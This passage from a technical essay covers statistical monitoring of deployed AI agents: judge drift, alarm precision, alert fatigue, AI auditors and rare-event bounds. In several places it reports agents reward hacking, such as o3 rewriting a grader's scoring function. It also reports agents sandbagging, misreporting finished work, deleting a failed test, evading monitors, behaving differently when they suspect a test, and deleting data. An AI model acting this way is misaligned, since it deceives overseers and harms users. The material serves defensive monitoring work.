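Splitting the score by segment detects local faults much better than the overall score does, but general faults much worse, so an operator who splits the score should keep the overall alarm too. The threshold of eight failures already accounts for running ten tests a day. With a hundred segments of two sessions each, at least one segment would have both sessions fail on 63% of normal days.

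A split also works only if the logs record the right variable. If every misrouted session fails, an operator who logged server type would see three failures in a row on the wrong type within about two days. A normal agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a run. Splitting by platform would have been useful for Anthropic, because the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Nobody can log every variable that might matter, and few people would think to log an idle period of more than an hour.

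Some experimental evidence supports monitoring topics separately. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a quality loss confined to one topic, on a measure where the cheap judge could not detect it. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild version of the loss at any of three grading budgets. A monitor that kept the topics separate detected it with the same budgets, though not in every run.

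A gradual rollout creates a particularly good segment. If a random tenth of users get the new version, both groups bring the same kinds of requests under the same conditions, so any difference between them comes from the version or from chance. For the example agent, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points after a week. Splitting users in half would reduce this to 1.6 but would expose five times as many people to a possible fault. Letting users choose their version is less informative, because those who pick the more thorough one may have harder work.

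### When the requests or the judge change

Suppose 80% of the example agent's requests are easy, with a 95% pass rate, and 20% are hard, with a 70% pass rate. The average is 90%. If the hard share doubles to 40%, the average falls to 85%, even though the agent handles each kind as well as before. The operator can check for this by weighting today's pass rates for easy and hard requests by their old shares, which gives 90% again. With 200 sessions, the reweighted score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so reweighting adds almost no noise here.

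A change in traffic can also hide a real decline. If the easy share rises to 95% while both pass rates fall by 3.75 points, the average is still exactly 90%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore changes in traffic that leave performance about the same and react to those that damage it. By that standard, an alarm is correct when a surge of hard requests gives more users bad results, even though rolling back the last update would not help them.

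A model's misbehavior rate can change considerably while it is deployed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more during a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI also edited the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in traffic explain only part of the variation.

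A new version of the judge is another common reason that scores change when the agent hasn't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of several judge models gave the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the larger of two sets. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different, specific comment on each. It did not do this on computer code, so a judge that works on one kind of material needs to be tested again on another.

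Even a judge that hasn't changed can come to agree less with people because the cases it grades have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift." For instance, a judge tuned on refund requests may misgrade the first questions about a new product.

Tools and test environments change as well. If a payment service starts returning dates in a new format, the agent may fail on refunds even though its model and instructions haven't changed. Such a failure is a real problem on live traffic, but a failure in a test environment may affect nobody, for example when a web page that a probe task needs has moved.

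### Telling the causes apart

An operator can find the cause faster if a few controls are already running when the alarm goes off. One is a frozen reference agent, an old version with fixed instructions that does the same probe tasks at the same hours as the live agent. Another is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-graded sessions that the current judge regrades regularly. The table assumes that one judge grades everything and that both agents use the same tools.

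| Cause | Live score | Live agent, probe set | Reference agent, probe set | Judge's grades on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is worse at everything | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| A shared tool or server fails | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Judge is stricter | Falls | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| Users bring harder requests | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Fault in sessions unlike the probes | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady |

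The last two rows are identical. An operator who attributes this pattern to more demanding customers may be overlooking something like the idle-session bug. Splitting and reweighting the live score can help, as can replaying some of the failed sessions.

**The reference agent** should not depend on the same provider as the live one. Otherwise, a routing fault like Anthropic's could degrade both, and the operator would mistakenly look for a broken tool. An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware avoids this. The difference between the two agents' scores is noisier than the live agent's score alone. On a 200-task probe set, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points, so detecting the same drop takes twice as many runs. It therefore makes sense to set the alarm on the live agent's score and use the reference to interpret it.

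**Pinning** a component, or fixing its exact version, rules it out as the cause of a change in the score, but also keeps the test from detecting changes in later versions of it. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, which puts 78 fixed questions to Anthropic's model every day through one pinned version of Claude Code. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with no significant change. But the 2026 faults were all in the product around the model, and a test that pins the product could miss such faults. An operator who wants to cover both the model and the product needs one run with everything pinned and another on the version that users get.

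LiveNerf would also have had trouble detecting the March 2026 change, even on the right version. When NinjaHawk deliberately lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to medium, accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a standard error of 3.9, which could easily be chance. The length of the model's output fell by 26%, so tracking length is a simple way to notice that someone has changed a setting.

The anchor set is used to detect changes in the judge. In Li's method, one betting detector monitors the live scores and another monitors the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades on the anchors. The agent's performance doesn't affect this gap, so a change in the gap means the judge has changed. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the live-score alarm or within a set number of sessions after it. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the agent.

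Li tested this with two real changes to the judge, on streams of 1,200 items. The first replaced a Gemini judge with a more lenient model. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on a set of assistant answers, after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. The second change was an instruction to grade more strictly, which lowered the live scores and could set off the main alarm. On the assistant answers, the rule correctly attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed them to the agent in the other ten.

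In half of those 120 runs, the agent had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs, reasoning that the main alarm can't be trusted until the judge is fixed. An operator should therefore recheck the agent after fixing the judge. The anchors also have to react quickly. When they were few and slow, the main alarm went off first, and the rule returned "agent" in most runs where only the judge had changed.

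Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 trial gradings of the anchors before deliberately switching judges. If the new judge gives more than half of them the same score, or barely separates good examples from flawed ones, the operator should not use it. If its ranking of the examples differs from the old judge's by more than either judge's own ranking changes on a second pass, the operator should regrade past sessions or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, adjusting them is enough. Zhang and Yang chose these limits after seeing much of their data, though the rule then gave sensible answers for two other pairs of judges. The same-score check does not work for a pass/fail judge, because such a judge should give most of the example agent's sessions the same grade.

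**Paired replay** runs two versions of an agent on the same saved requests, which removes differences in traffic. Williams and colleagues cut saved conversations off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. For one misbehavior, using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, and smaller errors to changes in what users asked.

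A replay of an agent's session cannot issue the same refund again, so it needs a substitute for the real tools. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses in coding sessions. A second model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also use the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

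### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Anchors come from old traffic, so they cannot show whether the judge is misgrading new kinds of sessions. People have to grade some current sessions to detect this. Prediction-powered inference combines a few human grades with many from the judge, measures the judge's bias on the human-graded sample and subtracts it (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

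*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version for pass/fail grades. Let $\hat p$ be the judge's pass rate on $n$ sessions. On $m$ other sessions, both the judge and a person give a grade, $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The corrected pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,300 sessions in a week, and people also grade 100 of those sessions, chosen at random. In that sample, the judge passes six sessions that people fail and fails two that people pass. The judge's pass rate is therefore four points too high, and the corrected rate is 86%.

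The variance has one part from each sample:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - \Delta^2}{m},$$

where $p$ is the judge's true pass rate, $d$ is the share of sessions on which judge and person disagree and $\Delta$ is the average gap. In the example, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/1300 + (0.08-0.0016)/100}$, or 2.9 points. The 100 human grades alone would give 3.5 points. The judge is therefore worth about 40 extra human grades, which is useful but modest. Over 90% of the remaining variance comes from the human-graded sample, so grading more sessions with the judge would hardly help. To reach two points, the operator needs about 240 human grades a week.

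High agreement can be misleading for an agent that usually passes. If an agent passes 90% of its sessions, a judge that passed every session would agree with people 90% of the time, but this formula would give the same result as the human grades alone. A judge that agreed less often would usually make the estimate noisier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) solves this by multiplying the judge's grades by a weight $\eta$ wherever they appear. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and 0 leaves the judge out. The paper estimates the best weight from recent data. In the example it is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.7 points.

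An alarm based on this estimate goes off when a cautious lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds a cautious upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however bad the judge is. That limit was 25% in most of the experiments, which is high for a team that has to respond to the alarms.

In a test on a question-answering model, with one human label and 15 unlabeled questions per step, the average error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. An alarm based on human labels alone came at about step 530, and one that also used a model judge's scores on the unlabeled questions came only slightly sooner, at about step 500. Using a better judge made a larger difference. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adaptive weight, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for a much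 smaller model.

These alarms are slow partly because they use a cumulative average. In a second simulation in glide's tutorial, the assistant's rate of made-up answers climbs from 28% and passes the 30% limit in week 18. The monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%. An operator who wants a faster alarm can correct each week's score separately and feed the corrected scores to one of the earlier detectors, with a threshold based on their noise.

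### Do probe results represent live behavior?

A probe set avoids most of these problems, but it measures the agent on tasks that somebody wrote, and old tasks can be a poor guide to current use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with newer OpenAI models. The misbehavior rates were usually within about a factor of three of those in real use. For six categories tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, the errors in these estimated rates were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The conversations were short and mostly involved no tools, so an operator would do better with tasks drawn from the agent's recent sessions.

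The agent may also recognize a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests, including SWE-Bench, as tests. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests.

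Models mention that they might be in a test much less often unprompted than when asked, and how often they do so depends on the scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute built a realistic copy of a coding agent's working environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could barely tell ordinary tasks in this copy from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research were easier to spot. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

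It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. OpenAI has written that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect differed between models in size and direction. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. The episodes that looked more like tests may also have been more obviously dangerous, and the paper found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

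A constant difference between test and live behavior does little harm to an alarm, but a change in how often the agent recognizes tests can make the alarm unreliable. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of sessions normally and in 5% when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 20% of the probe tasks. The violation rate on the probe set is then 9%. An update raises the normal rate to 12% and makes the agent suspicious of 60% of the probes. The measured rate falls to 7.8%, even though live behavior has gotten worse. An operator can guard against this by building probes from recent real sessions, occasionally asking a model to distinguish them from live ones, and investigating whenever the gap between the probe and live scores widens.

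## What do false alarms do to the people who answer them?

How people respond to an alarm depends partly on how often earlier alarms pointed to real problems. The share of alarms that do is called **alarm precision**. It can be very low even when the detector is accurate, because real problems are rare.

Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in 10 of 100,000 sessions. A detector that reads every session catches 95% of these bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. On average it flags 9.5 bad sessions and about 1,000 good ones, so its alarm precision, the share of flagged sessions that are bad, is 0.94%. A reviewer would open about 106 flagged sessions for each real violation.

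If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are bad (the base rate), $s$ the share of bad sessions that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of good sessions that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to software that detects computer break-ins. In an introductory example, a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people expect a much higher figure because they ignore the base rate.

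The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 95% of bad sessions.

| Share of sessions that are bad | 1% of good sessions flagged | 5% of good sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 68% |
| 1 in 50 | 66% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.19% |

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the example with 10 bad sessions, catching all of them instead of 95% would raise the precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one good session in 10,500.

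The same arithmetic applies to an alarm on a daily score, where the base rate is how often the agent gets worse. If the example agent has two lasting falls to 85% in a year, and each counts as one alarm, the five-point rule gives two real alarms and about six false ones, so roughly one alarm in four is real. If the operator applies the rule to 20 independent metrics, it gives about 117 false alarms a year, and fewer than 2% of alarms are real. With a single metric and a limit of 33 failures a day, about two in three alarms are real.

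### What security analysts report

Most research on people who answer software alarms comes from security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that review alerts about possible attacks on an organization's computers. Precision there can be extremely low. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, or about two to 13 a day.

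The best-known study of how security analysts view false alarms is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in one of every four.

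The interviews showed that "false positive" covers two things. Sometimes a tool raises an alarm when no security event has taken place. More often, according to the analysts, the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the cause is legitimate. Analysts call this a benign trigger. For example, one rule looked for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. A customer sold furniture called drop tables, and every sale set off the alarm. In another center, the team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

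In the center with 24,000 or more alerts a day, 49% of alerts correctly matched the detector's pattern, but the activity had a business reason. Recognizing the pattern more accurately would not remove any of these alerts.

Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms can lead to burnout and desensitization. Their example is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff at the company's center in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. Earlier false alarms may explain both decisions, though a single case isn't enough to establish that.

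The study did not measure whether analysts responded less after more false alarms. Senior managers chose many of the participants, and most of the centers served or belonged to security companies. The study is still good evidence of the kinds of alarms analysts face, but this sample makes it weaker evidence of how common each kind is.

By contrast, an earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), found that analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem. It also found that managers and analysts disagreed about their centers' problems, so the answer may depend on who is asked. Alternatively, some analysts may not count benign triggers as false positives.

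Field tests of analysts' decisions are rare. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) reviewed 257 documents for *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* and found that research had paid little attention to whether operators can explain their decisions. They then showed 12 employees of one security operations center (SOC) real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases, but could hardly ever give a correct justification. This suggests that experienced people can still sort alarms fairly well in a noisy center. The study did not vary the number of false alarms, so it doesn't show how the employees would have done with fewer. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 40 participants that would test analysts under a high alert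 volume, but leaves it to future work.

### Vendor surveys

Most of the dramatic figures on alert fatigue come from surveys by security companies. Security Magazine summarizes a 2022 report on cloud security in which 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, Chuvakin, who works at Google, collects many such figures, including one that 43% of teams turn alerts off at least occasionally, but he calls much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless".

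Survey figures on ignored alerts are hard to interpret. In Chuvakin's list, teams receive 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. Techzine reports a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI, in which the daily number fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, yet 63% went unaddressed. If teams had handled as many alerts as before, the ignored share would have dropped to about 51%. They may have had less time, or respondents may have given rough guesses in both years, and self-reports can't show which. An ignored alert also isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue, since skipping alerts that are nearly always harmless can be a sensible use of time.

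Alert fatigue has both a broad and a narrow definition, which adds to the confusion. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, says it emerges when the share of uninvestigated alerts, the false positive rate or the decline in decision quality exceeds what a center tolerates. By that definition, a team with noisy tools could have alert fatigue on its first day, before anyone's responses have changed. In the narrower sense, alarm fatigue is a change in how people respond, and measuring it requires a record of their responses.

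### Where researchers measured the response

When false alarms make people respond less to true ones, psychologists call it the "cry wolf" effect. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, alarms of varying reliability interrupted people working on a computer task. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, responding to about half if half were real. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

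If operators behaved this way, a stricter threshold could lead to a faster response even though the alarm comes later. The example agent, which falls to 85% twice a year, illustrates this.

| Daily rule | Chance of an alarm per day after the fall | Share of alarms that are real | Average wait for an alarm | Average wait for a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more failures | 53% | 26% | 1.9 days | 7 days |
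| 33 or more failures | 30% | 65% | 3.3 days | 5 days |

The last column multiplies the chance of an alarm by the chance that someone acts on it. This is probably too pessimistic about both rules, because a team that gets two alarms in three days is likely to take the second more seriously. But it shows that comparing detectors only by detection delay can favor the wrong one.

In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these unnecessary alarms a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, and busy shifts may bring both more alarms and slower responses, so workload could explain part of the delay. Nurses may also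 have known which monitors were unreliable, in which case responding slowly to them was partly good judgment.

Wickens and colleagues (2009) analyzed 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths, and found that 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centers with more false alerts, but there was no sign that they missed more true alerts or reacted to them later. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off, because they were already watching the traffic.

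These results may differ because controllers could see the aircraft for themselves, while laboratory participants had little to go on except the alarm. None of the three studies tested this explanation. Operators of AI agents may be closer to the laboratory participants. Few of them read sessions all day, so when the alarm for a three-point drop goes off, they usually have no independent impression of whether the agent has got worse.

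### AI auditors reading agent logs

An operator with too many sessions to read can have a language model flag the suspicious ones. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well this works. They used MALT, a dataset from METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models. MALT contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. People had checked 2,690 of them for behaviors such as reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly).

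In one record, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. All the auditors recognized this as reward hacking.

METR found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of benign ones. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models added. At the same false-positive rate, the best monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is less informative about real use because METR told models to sabotage their tasks, then edited those instructions out of the models' reasoning.

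A news article, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives the catch rate for reward hacking as 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, an alarm precision of 40%. The 3,000 can't be a count of false alarms from MALT at a 5% false-positive rate, because 5% of all 9,243 runs that METR reviewed as benign or presumed benign is only about 460. The figure must come from other data, a different rate or a projection to a larger number of sessions.

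A 98% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate produce three false alarms for every two catches only if 3.3% of sessions are bad. METR warns that the frequency of bad behavior in MALT does not show how common it is in general, because METR went looking for it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading a monitor each appeared in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. If an auditor were as accurate on a behavior that occurs in 2% of sessions as the best auditors were on reward hacking, its precision would be 29%, or five false alarms for every two catches. At the same accuracy, a behavior that occurs in one session in 1,000 would produce 51 false alarms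 for each catch.

An agent's traffic determines whether that is too many. At a base rate of 2%, the auditor would flag about 14 of the example agent's 200 daily sessions, four of them correctly. One person spending ten minutes on each flag could review them all in a little over two hours. An agent with 20,000 sessions a day would produce about 1,370 daily flags, enough to occupy 29 people full-time. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every bad case but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is.

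### What the remedies can hide

Operators can reduce the burden by grouping alarms, ranking them, adding context, letting a model sort them, or removing some rules. Each method works by making some alarms less visible, so it can also hide a real problem.

**Grouping** combines alarms that probably share a cause. If a payment service fails, the example agent's task success falls, human takeovers rise, and retries increase costs. One notice listing all three is more useful than three separate ones. Grouping can also reveal problems, because several weak signs on one computer may justify an investigation that none would justify alone. However, a second fault that starts during the outage may be grouped with the first and missed, so the operator should check that every metric in the group has returned to normal after the payment service recovers.

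Ranking alerts has the best experimental support. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked security alerts by five signs of risk: the severity assigned to the rule, the number of alerts on the same machine or account in a short time, the number of different rules involved, the rarity of the alert, and irregular timing. They measured how often a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. The average across eight datasets was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for a random order.

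If the scores of true and false alerts follow bell curves of equal width, an analyst would have to read about 13% of the false alerts to find 80% of the true ones with the combined ranking, and 51% with severity alone. One company's detection system in the study produced 15,060 alerts in a week. If the averages applied there, the combined ranking would cut the analyst's daily load from about 1,090 alerts to about 270, which is still a lot of work.

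The study tested rankings but did not test analysts, and four of its five environments were testbeds. Companies that use the approach have reported large gains, such as a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, but Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotal.

A ranking like this puts common, regular, isolated alerts at the bottom. An agent that miscalculates one refund in the same way every night would produce such alerts. Reading a random sample of the low-ranked alerts is a useful but limited check. If all 60 alerts in a sample are harmless, as many as 5% of the low-ranked alerts could still be real problems.

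Added context helps people reject a false alarm quickly. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alarms include an explanation and information about the organization's systems and activities. For an agent, the alarm could show recent updates, the mix of requests, the number of sessions and a few failed examples next to the score. The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews. Context can also suggest the wrong explanation. If the alarm mentions that a large customer joined on Monday, a tired engineer may blame the customer's difficult requests and close the alarm without reading any sessions.

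**Automatic triage** adds a second model that reviews what the first one flagged. If the second model keeps 90% of the 9.5 true alarms from the example at the beginning and only 5% of the 1,000 false ones, about 8.6 true alarms and 50 false ones remain. Precision rises from under 1% to 15%, but about one real case is lost. However, the second model is likely to make mistakes on the same sessions as the first. If it keeps half of the false alarms instead of 5%, precision is only 1.7%.

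Two models can also agree because both accept the agent's own account. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used AI to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the investigators noticed that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted an agent's version of events without questioning it. An operator who uses automatic triage should have people regularly check some of the alarms it dismisses, as well as those it passes on.

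When a security rule gives too many false alarms, analysts often add an exclusion for the harmless cause. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced these exclusions through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique.

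In one case, a legitimate Windows program kept setting off a rule that detects attempts to steal passwords from a computer's memory, so the maintainers added an exclusion for that program. The change was reasonable, but the rule contains no instruction about when to reconsider it. False alarms give the person who receives them a reason to add an exclusion, but nobody in particular has a reason to remove it later.

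Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. An ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of those that depend on a file's path or name by choosing the right filename. An agent could create a similar gap without an attacker. If the operator excludes sessions the agent has labeled as tests, an agent that mislabels real sessions will remove them from the score. An exclusion should depend on something the agent can't write, such as the account that started the session.

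The field test with 12 analysts is another reason to be cautious about exclusions. If people often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, an exclusion based on their stated reason may suppress the wrong sessions. An expiry date on each exclusion would force someone to review it. Removing a noisy rule altogether is simpler, but a quarter of the attack techniques in SigmaHQ's collection have only one rule, so deleting it would leave the technique uncovered.

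### From security alerts to behavioral scores

The security findings apply most directly to individual flagged sessions, because someone has to open each one and decide whether it is a problem. The example agent's five-point rule, which applies to a daily score, gives a false alarm only about every two months. The hospital study linked alarms in the previous two hours to slower responses, so it gives little reason to think that six false alarms a year would wear people out in the same way. The comparison is more reasonable for a team with ten agents and 20 metrics per agent, which would get about three false alarms a day under that rule.

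A 29-failure day can be pure chance, in which case the remedy is a longer window or a stricter threshold. The score can also fall because customers bring harder requests, which is close to a benign trigger. More data will then only make the alarm more certain, so the operator needs to adjust the baseline or reweight the score instead. Recording every alarm as "chance", "real change, harmless", "judge or tool fault" or "real problem" would show which remedy is worth the effort, which a single "false positive" label would not.

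An agent that fails honestly can also look like one that cheats. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell the two apart, and counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. Under one of its criteria, a good monitor may flag up to 20% of honest failures. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of honest failures and 2% of honest successes. If the example agent never cheats, the monitor flags 3.8% of its sessions when its pass rate is 90%, and 5.6% when its pass rate falls to 80%. An operator would see suspected cheating rise by almost half, when the agent had only become less capable.

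For a behavioral score, however, nobody has to read every flagged session. The operator can instead track the share of sessions flagged and raise an alarm when it increases. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the share of bad sessions doubles from 2% to 4%, the flagged share rises from 6.9% to 8.7%. Detecting this with 80% power and a 1% false alarm rate takes about 2,000 sessions, or ten days for the example agent. A perfect detector would need about 600 sessions, so the auditor's mistakes triple the data needed without adding hundreds of cases to anyone's review queue.

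This works only while the auditor's error rates stay constant. If an update makes the auditor flag 7% of good sessions instead of 5%, the flagged share rises by two points, slightly more than if bad behavior had doubled. Regrading an anchor set would reveal the cause. The operator should also have people read a random sample of the flagged sessions every week to measure alarm precision and see what the agent is doing.

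## How should rare, severe behavior be watched?

Some of the worst things an agent can do happen too rarely to affect a pass rate. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

Suppose an agent deletes data without permission in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and an update raises that to 5 in 100,000. If every such session counts as a failure, the pass rate falls by 0.004 percentage points. The sample-size formula gives about 565 million sessions to detect a fall that small from a 90% pass rate. A service with 100,000 sessions a week would need more than a century to collect that many, and about five users a week would lose data during that time. The pass rate may not fall at all if the agent also finishes the task and the judge grades only task completion.

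An alarm on the percentage change in deletions will often be false when deletions are rare. If an average week has one deletion, a week with two is a 100% increase, but two or more occur by chance in about 26% of weeks.

### What a clean record shows

An operator who has never seen an unauthorized deletion can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate is $p$ and sessions are independent, the chance of no events in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

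$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ sessions without the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs 30,000 sessions without an event. The example agent takes 150 days to reach that number. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take it 1,500 days, or just over four years. Few operators will have a long enough record for one version, because an update that changes the agent's behavior makes the earlier sessions much weaker evidence. A single event raises the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, so the operator would then need 47,000 sessions to support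 a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper from 2002, warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the service with 100,000 sessions a week had 30,000 clean sessions in testing and takes the upper limit, 1 in 10,000, as its normal rate. It then expects ten deletions a week and might set an alarm at 20. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the average is one deletion a week, and a rise to an average of five would set off that alarm in fewer than one week in a million.

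The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate that includes what else the operator knows, such as how often earlier versions deleted data. An estimate that leaves this knowledge out isn't neutral, because it still depends on the starting assumption. After 30,000 clean sessions, one standard "noninformative" assumption gives an average rate of about 1 in 30,000, and another gives about 1 in 60,000.

### Weekly counts

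Once events do occur, the operator can count them each week. When each session has a tiny chance of an event, the binomial distribution turns into the simpler Poisson distribution, as ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution* explains. With $n$ sessions and an event rate of $p$, the expected count is $\mu = np$, and the chance of exactly $k$ events is

$$P(X = k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

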